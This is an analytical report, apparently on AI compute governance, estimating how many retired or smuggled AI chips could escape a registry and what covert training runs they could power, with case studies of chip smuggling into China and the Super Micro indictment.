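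The A100's biggest handicap is arithmetic speed, especially where training can use FP8, when it takes about 6.3 A100s to match one H100 at equal efficiency. Its memory is much less of a problem. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,120 gigabytes, which fits on 14 A100s, plus some more for intermediate results. The A100's memory is also more than half as fast as the H100's, which helps explain why the chip remains popular for answering users' queries, a task that often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed.

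The link speeds in the table apply only inside a server. Between servers, the chips depend on network cards, switches and cables, which a broker may have sold separately. Even in Meta's purpose-built network, Salpekar and colleagues found that the delay between racks in the same zone was seven times the delay within one rack. A thousand loose A100s are therefore worth much less to a covert program than 125 complete servers with their network.

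Princeton CITP argues that power per operation decides when a company switches a chip off. The extra electricity cost would hardly stop a state. A thousand A100s at full power would take 74 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and use about 710 megawatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $71,000, compared with $20,000 for H100s using FP8, excluding cooling and the rest of the server in both cases. The extra power would also make a site easier to notice. Matching a thousand H100s in FP8 would take about 6,300 A100s, which would draw 2.5 megawatts instead of 0.7, still well below the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellite images become a reliable means of detection.

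Frequent failures would slow training on this scale but not prevent it. At the failure rate of the Llama 3 run, a run on a thousand chips would stop unexpectedly about every two days. If old A100s caused ten times as many stops, a 74-day run would have about 350. Salpekar and colleagues needed up to 10 minutes to restart a job on about 100,000 GPUs. Even at 10 minutes each, 350 restarts would take 58 hours, or about 3% of the run, plus the time to repeat any unsaved work.

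Support and spare parts are harder to replace. Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years, so most retired chips no longer have one. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed at a rate of 2% to 5% a month, and that many cases needed repair by the vendor. A covert program could not call the vendor and would have to take parts from other machines. The end of software support is less serious, because the last version compatible with a chip keeps working after Nvidia ends support. Tom's Hardware describes older cards as still "plug-and-play" with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Over time, however, programmers would have to adapt new training software to old chips themselves.

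### What survives when a server is scrapped

Taking a server apart destroys very little computing power, because each AI processor and its fast memory are sealed in one package. Apart from the modules that carry these packages and the baseboard that links them, the server's parts are fairly ordinary, including central processors, memory modules, drives and power supplies.

| Part | Use after the server is dismantled |
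|---|---|
| Processor package with its memory | Keeps all the chip's computing power if undamaged |
| Module circuit board | Works as before, or supplies parts for repairs |
| Baseboard | Needed to rebuild an eight-chip server |
| Ordinary memory, drives and central processors | Sell separately for use in other computers |

Inspectors most need to account for the package. Its memory is hard to reuse separately because the manufacturer bonds it into the package, whereas a gaming card's memory is in separate chips. A module with a bad resistor or power component may seem dead even though its package still works, and Titan's failing boards show that such faults can be common. The baseboard has almost no computing power, but the modules cannot work together as the manufacturer intended without one.

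Tom's Hardware, citing the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, reports that Chinese firms were stripping used A100s and H100s and building them into cheap inference systems. The report gives no numbers, and inference is less demanding than training. Still, a company can truthfully record a server as scrapped while all eight of its accelerators are working in another machine, so a record of destruction has to cover each processor package.

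### How slowly a hidden stock shrinks

Suppose a state has hidden 10,000 working H100s and can get no more. The table applies three of the failure rates above, rounded and held constant, with no repairs.

| Basis for the yearly loss | Yearly loss | Chips left after 5 years | Chips left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 replacements on Delta | 0.4% | 9,800 | 9,610 |
| Failures on Titan | 4% | 8,150 | 6,650 |
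| All GPU-related stops in the Llama 3 run | 11% | 5,580 | 3,120 |

The first row is probably too optimistic for chips that train around the clock, and its ten-year figure extends far beyond the period Cui and colleagues observed. The last row is probably too pessimistic for mid-life chips because it counts every GPU-related stop as a permanent failure. Wear in old age would increase losses, and repairs would reduce them. If workshops repaired half the chips that fail at the 11% rate, about 7,500 would be left after five years.

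Inspectors could not rely on such a stock wearing out. Even the 5,580 chips still working in the worst case could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 50 hours, compared with 28 hours for the original 10,000. Cutting off spare modules, baseboards and repair services would speed up the decline, which gives inspectors a reason to monitor workshops and parts dealers as well as sales of complete chips.

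## Estimates of how much training compute used chips could supply

Nobody has measured how many retired accelerators go missing, so an estimate of their combined computing power depends on assumptions about how much computing power the industry has sold, how long owners keep their chips, what share of retired chips drops out of the registry, how many of those one program could gather, and how well it could use them. Reasonably good data exist only for the amount sold.

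### What the 20 million counts

The sales data come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. Koopmanschap and Barten use its figures to put the world total at 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of them to an owner. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research would trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings.

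Koopmanschap and Barten give this figure in chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. The two are easy to confuse because both totals are near 20 million. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 20.7 million physical chips, or 18.1 million H100-equivalents, from 2022 through late 2025, with the last quarter incomplete. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the full total at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

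Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for China, 1.12 million, shows that they count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Chinese companies bought the vast majority of Huawei's Ascend chips and of the chips that Nvidia designed around US export rules. In the quarterly estimates, these come to about 3 million physical chips but only 1.09 million H100-equivalents, largely because Nvidia's H20 has just 15% of an H100's speed. Google's share also supports this reading. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total.

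Measuring chips in H100-equivalents can undervalue old ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares peak speeds in 8-bit formats, but older chips often have to train in 16-bit. An A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100 in either format. Google's TPU v4 counts as 0.14 of an H100 in 8-bit but 0.28 in 16-bit, based on the chip speeds listed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026).

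The 20 million figure is also a year old. Epoch AI now finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The industry sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so at that pace it would sell about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports consistent growth in computing capacity of 2.6-fold in a year, which would raise 20 million to 52 million. It also reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all the chips it tracked in 2022 and 2023 combined. The calculations below use a round 50 million. Most of Epoch AI's individual estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

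These totals count chips sold, including some that have not yet been installed. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. An inspector who counted only working racks on the first day of an agreement could therefore miss a fifth or more of the world's computing power.

Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, and it mainly uses purchase evidence to assign chips to owners. An A100 that Microsoft bought in 2022 and sold in 2026 could therefore still be counted as Microsoft's. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million unaccounted for as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That is reasonable for new chips but does not hold for used ones, because a chip with a known first owner can go missing after that owner sells it.

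### How much retires while sales are growing

Suppose sales of computing power grow k-fold each year and every chip lasts L years. The chips that retire this year are the ones sold L years ago, and their computing power as a share of this year's sales is

1 ÷ k^L.

With threefold annual growth and a five-year life, the share is 1 ÷ 243, or 0.4%. With the more recent growth rate of 2.5, it is about 1%. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's chips typically last three to six years, and a three-year life would raise the share to about 6% at the more recent growth rate.

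The formula assumes steady growth, although sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and then slowed. Its estimates are still roughly the right size. Chips sold in 2023 had about 4% of the computing power of those on course to be sold in 2026, and the formula predicts between 4% and 6% for a three-year gap.

Epoch AI can therefore ignore retirements when it estimates the world total, but inspectors enforcing a fixed FLOP limit cannot. The table applies chip lifespans of three and five years to Epoch AI's figures. The numbers for 2025 and 2026 include the extrapolation above.

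| Year of sale | H100-equivalents sold | Retirement after 3 years | Retirement after 5 years | Missing at a 1% leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million | 2025 | 2027 | 2,800 |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 2026 | 2028 | 13,000 |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 2027 | 2029 | 53,000 |
| 2025 | about 13 million | 2028 | 2030 | 130,000 |
| 2026 | about 33 million | 2029 | 2031 | 330,000 |

The figure in the first row is too low because Epoch AI's estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in late 2022 for Google and in 2024 for the other designers. They leave out every A100 sold in 2020 and 2021, and those are the chips most likely to be on the used market already.

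About 97% of the computing power in the table comes from chips sold since the start of 2024. A registry that recorded only those chips would miss the other 3%, which is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### What changes if an agreement stops the growth

An agreement might freeze the world's stock of computing power but let owners replace the chips they retire. In the long run, the amount they retire each year would equal the stock divided by the chips' lifespan in years. If chips last five years and the stock is frozen at its 2025 level of 20 million H100-equivalents, owners would retire 4 million H100-equivalents a year. If 1% of those leaked, 40,000 would be lost each year. At the late 2026 level of 50 million, owners would retire 10 million a year, and 100,000 would be lost.

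Some of the missing chips will break. If F chips go missing at the end of each year and a share a of the hidden chips fails annually, the number still working after five years is

F × (1 − (1 − a)^5) ÷ a.

If 40,000 chips were lost each year for five years and failed at the Titan supercomputer's annual rate of 4%, about 185,000 would still work. The lowest failure rate in the previous section (0.4%) gives 198,000, and the highest (11%) gives 161,000. Failures make little difference over five years because most of the missing chips have not been hidden for long.

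S ÷ L gives only the average number of retirements per year, and most chips in the stock are new. If growth stopped at the end of 2026 and every chip lasted five years, retirements would rise from fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 to 33 million in 2031, as the table above shows. The five-year total is about the same as S ÷ L implies, but most of it comes in the last two years. Inspectors would therefore have time to build the registry before the largest batches arrived. They would still need to track the early ones, because even 2,800 missing H100s would be enough to exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

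A freeze could also lengthen the life of chips. If an agreement halted production altogether, owners could not replace their old chips with more efficient ones and would probably run them until they broke. Doubling the average life from five years to ten would halve the number retired each year. But the freeze would also make each used chip more valuable, and the leakage rate might rise because thieves and brokers would have a stronger motive.

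### What one real lot could train

In October 2026, a company called Core 4 Solutions listed 9,600 used A100s on eBay, according to Tom's Hardware. The $59.7 million asking price covered 300 decommissioned racks containing the A100s and 4,200 AMD central processors. The lot amounts to nearly 1% of the A100s and A800s (a version for China) that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold from 2022 on.

At 312 trillion FLOP per second each in FP16, the chips have a combined rated speed of 3.0 × 10^18 FLOP per second, the same as about 3,000 H100s. The calculation here assumes that a buyer achieves 40% of that. This is lower than the 50% in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, to allow for the faults and mismatched parts of an old cluster. Then:

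10^24 ÷ (0.4 × 3.0 × 10^18) ≈ 835,000 seconds, or just under 10 days.

The next table extends this to other proposed limits and to existing models. The figures for the first three models come from Rahman, who uses Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI lists the fourth, xAI's Grok 4, as the largest known training run.

| Total FLOP | What it corresponds to | Time on the 9,600 A100s |
|---|---|---|
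| 10^24 | Limit in the draft treaty | 10 days |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 32 days |
| 10^25 | Ceiling suggested by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 97 days |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 203 days |
| 6.6 × 10^25 | GPT-5 | 21 months |
| 10^26 | Reporting threshold in a California law, SB 53 | 2.6 years |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 13 years |
| 10^27 | Limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 26 years |

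A single public listing offers enough hardware to repeat GPT-4's training computation in about seven months, but far too little to train a current frontier model. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the gap is widening. Matching GPT-4's number of operations would not guarantee an equally good model, because a program would also need training data and skilled engineers. However, training methods have improved since GPT-4, so the same number of operations would achieve more today.

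Chip failures would add little time to the longer runs. If 4% of the A100s failed each year and nobody replaced them, the run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2.8 years instead of 2.6. Electricity for the run would cost about $18 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than a third of the asking price.

There is a limit to how long any developer would want to wait. If chips and methods keep improving, a very long run finishes after a shorter one that started later with better tools. Rahman uses a formula from earlier work by Sevilla and colleagues, in which the longest sensible run is

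T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates (chips 1.37 times better per dollar each year, methods 3 times more efficient, spending up 3.5-fold) the limit is about four and a half months. A strict agreement would slow all three. Rahman assumes 6%, 50% and 3% a year, and the limit becomes 740 days.

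An agreement that succeeds in slowing AI progress therefore makes a slow covert training run more worthwhile. The eBay lot could reach only about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in four and a half months, but about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 740 days, which exceeds the two lower limits in the table and is somewhat below 10^26.

This lot is almost 190 times the size of the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Because the seller advertised it openly, inspectors could easily handle it through a registry by asking the seller for 9,600 serial numbers before anything shipped. They would have more trouble with lots sold through private quotes.

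### How much power old chips draw

Based on Epoch AI's data, an A100 needs about 1.8 times as much power as an H100 for the same work, and 2.7 times as much as Nvidia's newer B200. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI, because servers, network equipment and cooling also use electricity. On that basis, the eBay lot would draw about 7.7 megawatts, while H100s with the same total speed would draw about 4.2.

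Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than roughly 10 megawatts. That much power could run about 12,500 A100s, 7,100 H100s or 4,200 B200s. (Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100s, which implies less overhead per chip.) At 40% of rated FP16 speed, the A100s would need about two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the H100s 13 months and the B200s nine months. Reaching 10^27 FLOP at that speed would take any of these sites at least seven years, though using FP8 would halve the time for the H100s and B200s. Used A100s are therefore a poor choice for a large program that has to keep its power use low, and the used H100s that follow them will be a better one.

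The 10-megawatt threshold is imprecise. It comes from a test in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, where the eBay lot would fall, so it does not show whether the classifier would recognize a data center of that size.

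There is a physical reason to expect the change in the upper part of the range. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they look out of place on small buildings. A 10-megawatt site fits in about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

Electricity records would help, since a utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar loads. Utility data would give inspectors a list of places to check, but it wouldn't show which of them were running AI chips.

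### Low, middle and high cases

The table below applies the assumptions to a world stock frozen five years earlier at 50 million H100-equivalents. It uses the long-run average for retirements. Running times are again based on 40% of rated FP16 speed, and power figures are based on chips as efficient as the H100.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in service | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Leakage rate | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
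| Hidden chips that fail each year | 11% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Missing and still working (H100-equivalents) | 33,000 | 462,000 | 2.5 million |
| Share of these that one program obtains | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| The program's computing power (H100-equivalents) | 1,000 | 46,000 | 740,000 |
| Time to 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 15 hours | 1 hour |
| Time to 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 63 days | 4 days |
| Time to 10^27 FLOP | 80 years | 21 months | 39 days |
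| Power | 1.4 MW | 65 MW | 1,000 MW |

Some evidence supports the service lives and failure rates, but the leakage rates and the share that one program could obtain are guesses. The high leakage rate is not absurd. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, which would be about 3% of everything sold by then. Each outer column also combines values that all push the estimate in the same direction, so the true figure is unlikely to be at either end.

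Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later. In the middle case, the program would have less than half of OpenAI's 2023 total. In the high case, it would have slightly more computing power than the Amazon data center in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses, which Epoch AI estimates has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity.

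Nobody could hide a site that size from satellites, so the high case is more useful as an estimate of how many chips could go missing than of what one building could do with them. The middle case is harder to judge. At 65 megawatts, it is well above the size at which satellites can reliably find a site, but Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively hides its data centers. The low case would probably escape satellite detection. It could pass 10^24 FLOP in a month and 10^25 in under ten months, but not 10^26 within Rahman's time limit.

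Spreading the chips over several sites would reduce the power drawn at each. Rahman found in a simulation that distance alone does not make scattered chips harmless, and rated chip tracking among the strongest countermeasures.

The leakage rate matters most. Varying it alone moves the middle case from 4,600 H100-equivalents at 0.1% to 138,000 at 3%. Varying the share that one program obtains moves it from 14,000 to 138,000. Service life has a much smaller effect (38,000 to 77,000), and failure rates have almost none (40,000 to 50,000). Whether outsiders can use Google's and Amazon's own chips changes the estimate by less than a factor of two, because Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the total. An audit of where a few thousand retired chips went would therefore improve the estimate much more than better data on how long chips last.

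Such an audit would be most useful at smaller owners. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so most retirements will start at these five companies. Suppose they lose track of 0.1% of the chips they retire and everyone else loses track of 3%. The average loss rate would be about 0.9%, close to the middle case, but more than nine-tenths of the missing chips would come from the smaller owners. More could come from the big five if they sell to brokers who keep poor records, because their chips could go missing from the registry after the sale.

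Working backward from each limit shows how good a registry would have to be. For each limit, the next table gives the computing power needed to reach it within 740 days, and the leakage rate at which a program would have that much computing power after five years. The other assumptions are the same as in the middle case.

| Limit on training | H100-equivalents needed | Power with A100s | Power with H100s | Leakage rate that would supply them |
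|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 40 | 0.1 MW | 0.06 MW | 0.0009% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 400 | 1 MW | 0.6 MW | 0.009% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,000 | 10 MW | 6 MW | 0.09% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 40,000 | 100 MW | 55 MW | 0.9% |

With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a registry that lost fewer than about one retired chip in 110 would keep the program below the limit, and satellites would have a good chance of finding the site if the registry lost more. At 10^26, the registry could lose only about one in 1,100, and a site with A100s would be at the threshold of reliable satellite detection. At 10^24, it could lose no more than one in about 115,000. No record of used goods is likely to be that accurate, so under the strictest limit inspectors would also need whistleblowers, intelligence and searches.

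## Investigations of AI chips diverted through resale

There is no audit of retired accelerators, so the closest evidence about leakage comes from investigations of chip smuggling into China. Since 2022 the United States has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China and has normally refused to grant one, and a large illegal trade has developed to evade the rule. Most of the chips in the documented cases were new, so the cases are only indirect evidence of what would happen to retired ones.

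### Two estimates of the same trade

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from diversion, when chips leave legitimate sales channels, and the other from resale to customers inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should be about the same.

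| | Diversion | Resale |
|---|---|---|
| Starting evidence | 12 cases from indictments and news investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents | Journalists' counts of sellers and reports of order sizes |
| Main guess | Share of diversion that anyone has detected (10% to 80%, median 25%) | Chips sold per seller each year (about 200 to 12,000) |
| Median result, H100-equivalents | 530,000 | 700,000 |
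| 90% range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

The diversion estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, as a rough reconstruction shows. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the servers in its largest case, Super Micro, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips in the second largest, Megaspeed. The midpoints of those ranges plus the ten smaller cases come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what the allegations describe is accurate. With a detection rate of 25%, the total is then

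190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

A detection rate of 80% would give an estimate of 190,000, and a rate of 10% would give 1.5 million. These estimates almost exactly match the ends of Epoch AI's published range, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The 25% rate is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no one has measured the rate for chips.

Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each one handles. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, then adds an allowance for chips that customers import without a broker. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. One vendor told the Times about an order for 2,000 chips.

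Counting sellers can overstate the number of chips if many of them are trying to get the same stock. *倒卖B300*, an October 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), suggests this could easily happen. It follows a broker who went to Shenzhen to find Nvidia's B300 servers. At a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying, he met 40 or 50 other people, all of them middlemen. After two months he had not completed any deals. The article concerns a later year and a newer product than Epoch AI's estimate.

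The two medians differ by only about a third, but the top of each range is roughly ten times the bottom, so the ranges were almost certain to overlap. The two estimates also share some evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and some of the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times traced in mid-2025 may be Super Micro servers that are also in the diversion evidence. Epoch AI averaged the two results and got a narrower range than either, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent.

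Two other estimates are compatible with Epoch AI's range but provide little independent confirmation of it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI modeled its resale calculation on CNAS's, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure.

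### How much of this concerns old chips

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 90% of the H100-equivalents in the 12 cases. In both, the buyers got new hardware from manufacturers, and at least half of the chips were B200s. Only three cases involve A100s, 466 in total. The largest, with 400, appears to be the Florida prosecution announced in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Epoch AI does not record whether these A100s were new or used.

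Epoch AI's model allows for many more A100s than the cases contain. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS estimate. If the rest were A100s, Epoch AI's total of 169,000 chips would include about 29,000 of them, three times as many as the lot on eBay, and the CNAS total would include about 45,000. Some of those A100s could have been unsold stock, so these figures do not show how many of the chips were used.

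Smugglers have mostly dealt in new chips with large price premiums, which weakens the comparison between smuggling and the 3% leakage rate in the previous section's high case. Retired chips may leak less because they are worth less, or more because their owners keep poorer records.

The Megaspeed case involved new chips, but it is useful for a registry because the evidence is a mismatch between the number of chips imported and the number found. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia cataloged the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove that any chips went to China, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none did. An inspector could still ask the company where the remaining GPUs are. The same comparison would work for a firm that buys used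 chips, but only if someone had recorded its purchases.

### What C4ADS found in public records

For its September report, C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate registers for evidence of smuggled chips. It did not estimate a total. Procurement records from July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026 showed that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, C4ADS found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also concluded that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

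Some of the purchases involved old models. The accompanying fact sheet, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), lists a contract for four A100s at a state research institute and a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. The institute's supplier was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. In a separate review of public documents, Reuters found that the Harbin Institute of Technology had bought a Super Micro server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. Given the A100's age, these machines may have been secondhand, refurbished or old stock from a warehouse, but the published descriptions are not detailed enough to tell which.

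The average price in the university contracts was about $30,000 per chip, well above the usual price of a used A100. Either many of the chips were newer models, or the resellers charged a large markup.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that a document named explicitly. The undercount may be enormous. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025. At that rate, more than 2,000 would have arrived during the six-and-a-half-month window for every one that C4ADS found in a university contract. Many buyers are companies that don't publish contracts, and C4ADS found that universities often bundled the chips into large orders with many other products. A registry that relied on invoices would also have trouble identifying chips in such orders.

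### China's market for used chips

The clearest reports of used hardware being resold come from inside China. In 2025, data centers there were removing RTX 4090D cards from their racks and selling them for 20,000 to 40,000 yuan each (about $2,700 to $5,500), according to TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*. The RTX 4090D is a gaming card that Nvidia designed around US export rules, and the data centers had been using it for AI. Operators needed to keep about 70% of their capacity busy to break even, but many were below 20%. Selling the cards brought in cash immediately, while rental income would have taken three to five years to cover the cost. TechRadar adds that some operators may have been making room for newer equipment.

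China launched hundreds of data center projects in 2023 and 2024, so many of these cards were probably only a year or two old. Nobody could have predicted their sale from a depreciation schedule. A registry would have to track sudden batches from failing companies as well as planned retirements.

Demand for used data-center chips rose later in 2025. In August, Chinese authorities told a range of companies to avoid the H20, the slower chip that Nvidia made for China (Bloomberg Government, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025). The Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes called this a ban. Its article *China reportedly turning to second-hand Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs after H20 ban* describes a surge of second-hand training systems from overseas and cites industry sources on "large volumes of retired high-end gear". This is the most direct published claim that retired accelerators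 reach China in bulk, although the Tom's Hardware summary of the article gives no quantities.

Price helps explain the demand. Industry sources told Reuters that an eight-chip H20 server would cost more than 1 million yuan ($139,400), according to a July 2025 report carried by BNN Bloomberg. A working A100 server does roughly twice as much arithmetic, though the H20 has faster memory, which matters more for inference. The same sources said some A100s and H100s in China had been running around the clock for years, which kept repair workshops busy.

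By June 2026 a five-year-old A100 server cost as much as $82,000 in China, triple its price in late 2025, according to James. If each server held the usual eight chips, the price per A100 had risen from about $3,400 to about $10,000. An American dealer quoted $2,800 to $4,500 for used A100s in April 2026, which suggests that Chinese buyers paid little or no premium in late 2025, but the June price was more than twice the dealer's highest quote.

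### What the price jump implies about supply

New hardware became more expensive at the same time. Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*, which summarizes the Financial Times, reports that the price of B300 servers rose from about 4 million yuan to more than 8 million in six months. Traders said that supplies had shrunk after the United States stepped up its investigations, and that Taiwan and Malaysia had tightened their controls. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* had reported in April that a crackdown on smuggling was reducing black-market supply while demand from Chinese technology companies was strong.

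The A100's price is therefore most likely due to buyers who couldn't get new chips bidding for old ones. The crackdown probably also kept out some used chips from abroad. From prices alone, we can't separate the two effects or determine whether more or fewer used A100s were sold in 2026 than in 2025.

The price of A100s tripled, so the supply of used ones that a buyer in China could get quickly was probably small compared with demand. If Chinese owners had had many spare A100s, a doubling of the price should have led many of them to sell, making a further rise unlikely. The number still working in data centers could be much larger, because an owner who needs the computing power may refuse to sell even at $10,000 a chip. Inspectors therefore could not use a high price as evidence that few old chips exist.

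High prices also attract chips from elsewhere. At the June price in China, the eBay lot would have been worth nearly $40 million more than its asking price, not counting the cost and risk of getting it there. An agreement that restricted new chips would probably create the same kind of price gap, and the leakage rate could rise just as old chips became more important. Inspectors could watch used-chip prices for early signs of increased leakage.

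The shortage continued into the winter. Caijing reported B300 quotes of more than 17 million yuan in October, against a factory price of about $550,000. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of South China Morning Post reporting, gives a quoted price of $3 million by early December. Resellers in Shenzhen said B300s were out of stock and that buyers who wanted immediate delivery had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s. This supports the idea that demand moved from new chips to old ones.

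A rule change can also push chips onto the resale market. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in other countries. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days, sellers were offering thousands of B300s intended for data centers with Chinese customers. These chips were recent rather than retired, and the offers may not have led to sales. Still, the episode suggests that a treaty could set off a wave of resale when it takes effect, since some owners would have less legal use for their chips. Inspectors would want serial numbers on file before that date.

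### The Super Micro indictment

Even a complete set of serial numbers helps only if inspectors can tell that a number belongs to the machine in front of them. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men over an alleged scheme to defeat that kind of check. All the servers involved were new. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager for the company in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The next two paragraphs describe allegations from the indictment, as summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

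Between 2024 and 2025, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer. False documents named the company as the end user, but a shipping firm repacked many of the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth went there over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Before the manufacturer's compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They later reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

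An inspector who only compared the numbers on stickers with a list could have found no discrepancies. Switching on a few servers and reading each chip's identity electronically would have exposed the replicas, because they had nothing inside that could respond. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) draw a similar lesson from the case, recommending that inspectors confirm that equipment works and examine labels for tampering. They also recommend checking company representatives' credentials against names submitted in advance, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

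The inspector would not have to test every machine. If a share f of the servers are fakes and the inspector picks n at random, the chance of missing all the fakes is

(1 − f)^n.

If every server is a replica, testing one is enough to find a fake. If only one in ten is a replica, testing 44 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. The inspector has to choose which servers to test, because the host could otherwise offer only real ones.

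Comparing the buyer's chip purchases with its power supply could also have raised suspicion before anyone visited a warehouse. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. Running them all would take roughly 150 megawatts, and according to the indictment, the buyer could neither store nor use that many servers.

Retired hardware would make the test harder. A server that doesn't start is suspicious in a new shipment but normal in a store of old equipment, so inspectors there would have to open the dead machines and check that they contained real processor packages.

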